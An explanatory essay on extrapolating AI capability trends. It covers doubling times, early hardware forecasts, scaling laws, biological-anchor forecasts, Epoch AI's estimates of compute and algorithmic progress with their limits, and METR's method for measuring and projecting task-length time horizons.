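# Extrapolating AI capability trends, and how much decision-makers need to know about them

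## What does it mean to extrapolate AI progress?

Extrapolating AI progress means measuring how fast some quantity connected with AI has grown and projecting that growth forward. Forecasters use this method to estimate when AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work. Many of them want to predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calls the method first-order forecasting in its textbook and says that most systematic AI forecasting relies on it. CeSIA adds that physical or economic constraints will eventually limit any such trend. They could do so before or after the event that forecasters want to predict.

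The quantities are either inputs or outputs. Inputs are what goes into building an AI system: computing power, data and better algorithms. Outputs are what the finished system can do, which researchers usually measure with benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) named the same three inputs but tracked only computing power, because the other two are difficult to track. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. An analyst can count it from the model's design, or estimate it from the number of chips and the days they ran, and OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Algorithmic progress, which means better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute, has no such natural unit.

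Inputs such as compute are easier to count than outputs such as test scores, but a forecaster who projects compute still has to show that more compute makes AI more capable. Outputs are closer to what people want to know, though anyone projecting test scores has to show that the tests resemble real work.

### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

Most of these quantities have grown by multiplication, so forecasters describe them by how long they take to double, called the doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months can be drawn on an ordinary chart and a logarithmic chart, each 100 millimetres tall. Equal distances up the side represent equal additions on the ordinary chart and equal multiplications on the logarithmic chart.

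| Years elapsed | Quantity | Height on an ordinary chart | Height on a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 mm | 0 mm |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 mm | 20 mm |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6 mm | 40 mm |
| 3 | 64 | 6.3 mm | 60 mm |
| 4 | 256 | 25 mm | 80 mm |
| 5 | 1,024 | 100 mm | 100 mm |

On the ordinary chart, the curve stays near the bottom for three years, and three quarters of the rise comes in the final year. On the logarithmic chart, every doubling adds 10 millimetres and the line is straight. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) used the growth of the Internet to show how much this difference affects what people notice. He wrote that the network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years, and everyone noticed. Both are fourfold increases and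 cover the same distance on a logarithmic chart.

A forecast date extrapolated from a steep straight line is fairly robust to a constant error in the measurements, but less so to an error in the slope. If every measurement is too high by a factor of ten, correcting them shifts the line without changing its slope, and the forecast date moves later by the time 3.3 doublings take. With a doubling time of seven months, that is just under two years, which matches the figure in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post by a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An error in the slope matters more the further out one projects. Ten doublings take five years at six months each, but six years and eight months at eight months each.

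Equal distances on a chart of AI time horizons may not represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and compared how difficult each task was for AI with how long it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

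### Measure, curve and level

To forecast from a trend, a forecaster chooses a measure, fits a curve to its past values, and decides what level of the measure counts as the event of interest. The forecast date is when the extended curve reaches that level.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind the post, sets out its measure, curve and level explicitly. The measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. The curve is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon against model release date, and it gives a doubling every 207 days since 2019. The level is one month of work, or 167 hours. The best model in the data, OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Reaching 167 hours would take a 91-fold increase, or six and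 a half doublings. At 207 days each, that is about 3.7 years, which gives a date around the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate was slightly later, mid-2029, because o3 was above the fitted line. Fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models moved the date to around 2027.

The choice of one month rests on two arguments. The first, which Kwa and colleagues take from the researcher Richard Ngo, is that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would beat humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The second is that a new employee takes roughly a month to learn enough about a company to be useful. Both may be right, but unlike the rest of the extrapolation, they can't be tested by adding data points to the curve.

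Any of the three steps can fail even if the other two hold. The measure fails if it tracks something other than what the forecaster has in mind, or if it shifts with the choice of test tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that enlarging the task set from 170 to 228 tasks reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, mostly because the new tasks lowered the scores of older models and raised those of recent ones. A measure can also become unreliable as models improve. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the phrase "getting harder to measure".

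The extrapolation will be wrong if growth speeds up or slows down. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval only about two years wide for their forecast date, but that interval covers noise in the data and choices of method. It excludes future changes in the trend and the gap between their tasks and real work, to which they attributed most of their uncertainty.

The chosen level is wrong if the trend line reaches it on schedule but the expected event doesn't happen, or if the event happens before the line gets there. Some of the people most worried about AI consider the choice of level the weak point of the whole method. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. It argues that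 the difficulty is knowing what height of the line corresponds to an important outcome in the world.

### From hardware curves to task lengths

The early forecasts extrapolated trends in computer hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted how many million instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 bought, using 150 machines built since 1900. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, held that AI improves as fast as its researchers' computers do. To estimate the computing power needed to match the brain, he started with the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS. His projected curve reached that figure, in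 cheap machines, in the 2020s.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the measure almost at once, in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). He asked whose computer was supposed to drive progress, and pointed out that if it was the median researcher's, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. The question mattered because, by Moravec's own later account, the machines available to AI researchers had stayed at about 1 MIPS for decades while the price of computing fell.

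In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) also explains unusually frankly how his estimate of the brain's computing power changed. In the 1970s he put it at a trillion operations per second, by counting switching events. In the mid-1980s he scaled up the retina comparison by number of neurons and got ten trillion. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 100 trillion. His target moved from ten trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer to 100 trillion in a $1,000 one, which is a hundred times as demanding. His forecast date stayed at around 2030 because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected. A forecast date that stays the same for a decade is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it hasn't changed.

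Kurzweil drew a similar chart with 49 machines and concluded that the doubling time was shrinking, from three years early in the twentieth century to one year at its end. This is called superexponential growth. He put the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he halved the figure but kept the date. Kurzweil argued that growth was so fast that even a large error in the estimate would shift the date by only a few years. With one doubling a year, a 200-fold error does shift it by less than eight years. But he was also counting a simpler kind of operation than Moravec, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper, so their figures are not strictly comparable. He also conceded that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and neither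 his curve nor Moravec's included a measurement of what AI could do.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis tracked the amount of computing used in the largest AI training runs, rather than its price. This amount had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. A two-year doubling time would have produced a sevenfold increase. Most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to run more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI did not predict what level of capability a given amount of computing would produce. It argued that policymakers should prepare for systems far beyond those of the day, but cautioned that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last.

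Training compute barely continued to grow at that pace. A later note, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling in the largest known training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten if the old trend had continued. The extrapolation failed even though the measure was sound, probably because of the cost. OpenAI had estimated that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware costing a few million dollars. At constant prices, three more years of tenfold annual growth would have required hardware costing several billion.

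The next advance came when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its size, training data and compute grow. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A formula fitted to such results is called a scaling law, and it plots as a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Scaling laws gave forecasters a reason to expect that more compute would reduce prediction error. But the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that a scaling law is a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another. Error in predicting text also doesn't directly measure how well a model can do practical jobs.

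METR's 2025 task-length chart partly closed that gap by plotting an output in units that anyone can understand. Older benchmarks had become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to separate them, so no single test could span several generations of models. Task length could, and it rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3. The chart's growth rate has so far held up better than its estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted under a pseudonym, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

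### Karnofsky's caution

Four years before METR's chart, Holden Karnofsky doubted that any such chart could predict when transformative AI would arrive, although he took the prospect very seriously. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, loosely defined transformative AI in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021) as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He did not object to extrapolation itself, and wrote that one can forecast when the world's population will reach 10 billion by simply extending the existing trend. But nobody has a measure of the "transformativeness of AI" that rises every year and can be extended in the same way.

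Karnofsky also did not expect a general measure of AI capability to fill the gap. Computers were superhuman at chess long before they could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, so their abilities have not followed a convenient progression from a fourth-grade science exam to a fifth-grade one and eventually to research worthy of a Nobel Prize. AI might instead match the brains of insects, then mice, then monkeys, in which case it could pass the fourth-grade exam only at the very end. Experts already disagreed about whether the same new result was huge or minor, and he saw no way to define the vertical axis of a graph of AI capability that they would not dispute fiercely.

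Asking experts for a date runs into the same difficulty, because their answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers, which Karnofsky thought the best of its kind, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061. Other respondents, asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, gave a median of about 2138. The two events sound nearly the same, but the medians were more than 75 years apart.

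Karnofsky's alternative was to project underlying quantities, such as the size and cost of AI models, and argue separately about what would follow. Water heated from 70°F to 150°F shows no bubbles, but one can predict that it will boil at 212°F. Similarly, few hospitals were overflowing in January 2020, but the growth in COVID-19 cases already pointed to a global emergency. Using this approach, he estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. The analogy with water holds only partly, because people know the boiling point from experience, whereas the corresponding figure for AI has to come from argument. The forecast Karnofsky relied on most, by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, derived that figure from comparisons with biology, much as Moravec had.

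He now looks too pessimistic about the axis. One possibility he mentioned was that AI would come to do whatever a human can do in 1 second, then in 10 seconds, and he expected such a progression to be confusing and hard to forecast from. METR measured something close to it for software tasks and found a fairly regular trend. METR's own guidance supports him on the level. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work, let alone automate all jobs. The test tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The human times are those of a capable newcomer without an experienced employee's background.

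## How far can trends in compute, data and algorithms be projected?

Karnofsky wanted forecasters to project the inputs to AI and argue separately about their effects. Most measurements of those inputs come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres. According to the November update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months.

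The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the growth in training compute, so higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If companies stopped raising their training budgets, training compute would double roughly every 20 months instead of every five. Performance per dollar has also risen unevenly, staying nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

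The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends the trend of fivefold annual growth to 2030 and projects models trained with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's. This figure assumes five more years of growth at the same rate (5⁵ = 3,125). To use it, decision-makers also need to know what the extra compute would achieve and whether anyone could supply it.

### What ten times the compute buys

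Researchers often write the scaling law for language models in this form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from its limited data. A and B set how large those two errors are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

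Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute, C, is therefore about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula while developing a model called Chinchilla, and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Other researchers later got somewhat different constants from the same data, so the example below is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to exact values. The example starts with a model of Chinchilla's size and divides each tenfold increase in compute equally between parameters and data.

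| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072, which is less than 4% of the total but 29% of the part that training can remove. The next tenfold increase is ten times as large but lowers the loss by only 0.051, because it removes 29% of what is left. The first increase takes the loss from 1.937 to 1.865, which is equivalent to choosing among 6.5 equally likely tokens instead of 6.9. That difference is hard to translate into practical ability.

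The loss also depends on the balance between model size and data. Putting the whole first tenfold increase into parameters would lower the loss only to 1.891, and no model of any size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens could get below 1.853. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier scaling laws had favoured larger models over more data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that correcting the balance reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.7.

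### How fast do the methods improve?

That correction is an example of algorithmic progress. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), describes two ways of estimating it. One is to choose a level of benchmark performance and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it fell. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date.

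The results differ enormously. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance falls 3-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and got anything from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. *The Price of Progress* (2025) started from what users pay. The price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and about 3-fold remained after an adjustment for competition and cheaper hardware. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* got its figure from a weighted average across capability levels, whereas the median of the same analysis was 16. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI.)

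The rate of algorithmic progress is hard to estimate partly because there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, or 244-million-fold in a year. Statistical models avoid such implausible results but require assumptions. One of Ho's models assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given date, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could have made the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Ho's own best guess is a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

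He also doubts that "algorithmic" is the right word. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold annual progress would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Much of the gain probably comes from better training data. It may also come from a few inventions that save more compute the larger the training run is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Projected to the scale of 2023 training runs, switching to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain, which was 72% of all the efficiency gains measured, on a logarithmic scale. The projection is the weak point, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the 2023 runs were about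 10,000 times larger.

### Effective compute over three years

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. If training compute grows fivefold each year, it grows 125-fold in three years. The growth in effective compute over that period also depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress one uses.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over three years | Growth in effective compute |
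|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's interval) | 8× | 1,000× |
| 3× | 27× | 3,375× |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 1,000× | 125,000× |
| 50× (high end of Ho's interval) | 125,000× | 15.6 million× |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from algorithms. Epoch's interval for compute growth implies growth of 64-fold to 216-fold over the three years, a much narrower range than the one in the table.

The multiplication also assumes that the two factors are independent. If many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, a slowdown in compute would slow measured algorithmic progress too. The highest estimates may also not apply to the most advanced models. A developer can match a large model with far less compute by training a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. This helps competitors catch up, but as Ho points out, it does not by itself let the leading company reach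 a capability that no existing model has. I would therefore not read the bottom row of the table as a forecast for the leading companies.

### From compute to a date: biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used a projection of effective compute to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

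She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology, or "anchors". Some started from the computing power of a human brain and assumed different lengths for the tasks the system had to learn to plan for, from seconds to years. Another added up the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. She then weighted the anchors by plausibility. Finally, she projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to find when someone could afford that much compute. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

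Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) to ask why its median now looks about twenty years too late. He relied on a comparison by John Crox, who checked the assumptions against Epoch's data. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. In Alexander's account the gap to be crossed was about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At 3.6-fold a year that takes 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes 12. (Cotra's median was later than this sum implies because she expected spending growth to slow.)

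Most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the later data suggested 200%. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. She acknowledged having done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

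Cotra revised her own forecast much earlier. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for transformative AI, since automating most machine-learning research would probably be enough, and she now thought that training on short tasks might suffice. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

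Critics objected that the anchors were arbitrary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, opened *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) with an imaginary conversation about Moravec's 1988 projection of strong AI by around 2010, to suggest that such comparisons had failed before. He saw little reason to expect a quite different machine to need the same amount of computation as a brain, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) singles out the evolutionary anchor, in which nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. Averaging several estimates reduces error if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not if the process that produced them has no connection with the answer.

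Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain planning over hours to days, barely changes the forecast. This shows that the extreme anchors had little effect, but not that the brain is the right comparison. As with Kurzweil's estimate of the brain, fast growth limits the effect of an error. An anchor too low by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by about five years at Cotra's growth rate and three at the observed one. But nobody can check whether the error is that small until transformative AI arrives. Later data could, however, test the report's growth rate, and correcting that alone brings the forecast much closer to current ones.

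### What could slow the growth

The length of training runs may be the first limit on compute growth. Epoch AI found that the leading runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and finish first. On the current trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

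Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in 2025, rather than the processors.

The leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole only by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Companies can also devote more of their existing compute to final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10%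 of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went to the final training runs of released models. Spending the entire research compute budget on one run would sustain fivefold annual growth for another 17 months, but would leave nothing for experiments.

Funding is a harder constraint to overcome. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Once the leading AI companies hold most of the world's chips, growing their compute 4-fold a year would require total capital spending to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. Doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of current world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. The 3,000-fold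 projection for 2030 faces the same constraint. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million today to about $52 billion in 2030.

Rising revenue is one reason to expect compute to keep growing rapidly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI. These figures support projecting rapid growth for another year or two, but not until 2030. Slower spending would not stop progress, because chips bought in earlier years keep working and the total stock grows even when annual spending is flat.

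For electric power, existing plans are a reasonable guide to the next two years, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about that long to build. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. If that means 12 gigawatts, and capacity then grows 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI alone would need about 470 gigawatts by the end of 2031, nearly as much as the United States now generates on average. Growth must therefore slow by the early 2030s, and local shortages could slow it sooner. However, Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) summarises a study for Google DeepMind that examined possible bottlenecks in compute, power and data up to 2030 and judged that each could likely be overcome.

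### Running out of text

The supply of human-written text is the least certain of these limits. In 2022 a commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* cited an estimate of 3.2 trillion publicly available tokens, compared with the 22 trillion data points her median transformative model needed. Epoch later put the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki.

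The scaling law allows a rough check, using Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model trained once on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 54 times as much as Grok 4, released in July 2025. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level in early 2028. Developers can delay needing that much text by repeating some of it or by training larger models on less, but both make training less efficient.

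Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could help if training data runs short. It can be valuable in distillation, where a model learns from a teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using 3% of the compute. But DistilBERT learned from a better model, which the most advanced model cannot do. Synthetic data can improve on the most advanced models only if something other than the generating model, such as a proof checker or a software test, separates good outputs from bad.

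Reinforcement learning supplies that kind of check. The model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The supply of tasks does not depend on how much people have written, but developers have to build them, and the method works best where success is easy to verify. Reinforcement learning also started as a small share of training budgets, so early increases added relatively little to total spending. If it takes 5% of a budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 45%, but the next tenfold increase more than quadruples the total. For this reason *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an analysis of the task-length trend, expected the recent burst of progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable fraction of compute spending.

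### When companies stop publishing the numbers

The shift to reinforcement learning has also disrupted the trend in training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports that each GPT model before GPT-5 was about 100 times larger than its predecessor. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model, according to a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. A forecaster who tracked only the size of the largest training run would have seen a pause while capabilities kept improving.

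Companies also disclose much less than they did when OpenAI drew its 2018 chart. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models since early 2025, and in the second half of 2026 its summary of findings still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. The fivefold growth rate is therefore well supported for 2020 to 2024 and partly an assumption since then. Analysts have to infer the missing figures. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that Epoch bases some estimates on a model's hardware and training time, some on its cost and some on its benchmark scores. It is circular to use estimates based on benchmark scores as evidence that compute improves those scores.

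When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, it is harder to tell why the model improved. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored well above the company's earlier trend on an internal capability index, but Anthropic did not publish its training compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed around 10²⁷ FLOP from the company's overall supply of chips. That is roughly what the long-run trend would predict, so if he is right, better methods or data probably explain the jump. If the true figure was several times higher, extra compute could explain much of the jump, and it might not be repeated at the next release.

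Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for its previous top model, Opus 4.6, which suggests a larger model but could also reflect a shortage of chips. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research but did not publish the details. Outsiders have to separate out the effect of compute before they can estimate how much the methods improved, so a threefold error in the compute estimate becomes a threefold error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

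Counting a company's chips is an imperfect substitute for knowing how much compute it used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Even an exact count would not show how many chips trained any particular model.

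## How is the length of task AI can complete measured and projected?

When a developer withholds a model's training compute, outsiders can still test the model once it is public. METR does this by measuring the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model can work on its own. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

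### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks and timing people on them. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. The shortest take a software developer a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is a shell script. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours. METR hired people with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They spent 2,529 hours on about 800 attempts.

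The listed length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

METR then gives the same tasks to the models. It connects each model to a program that provides tools, and runs the model several times on every task. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance.

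Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a human. Fitting the curve means choosing h and β to make the observed passes and fails as likely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

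Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6, and the curve then predicts these success rates:

| Time the task takes a human | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

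The last row goes far beyond the data, because none of the tasks behind this estimate was longer than 30 hours. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and found that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

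Some work is worth handing to an AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR cannot measure a horizon for that level of reliability. In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied, almost error-free tasks for each range of task lengths, which is more than its whole suite contained.

### From horizons to a doubling time

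METR finds the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and dividing one by the slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025 the result was 212 days, or about seven months. A later version of the paper, which added o3, gave 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

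METR revised its estimates in January 2026, using the larger task set. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The doubling time was 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. A quoted doubling time therefore needs a start date.

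The horizons have become longer and less certain. The first four rows of the table below are METR's January estimates. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
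| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14 and a half hours. In March it found that its fitting procedure penalized large values of β, the slope parameter, which made all the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

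In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It posted its warning about horizons above 16 hours the same day, which suggests that the new model had reached that range. The old tasks could do little more than set a lower limit on the horizon of a model that strong.

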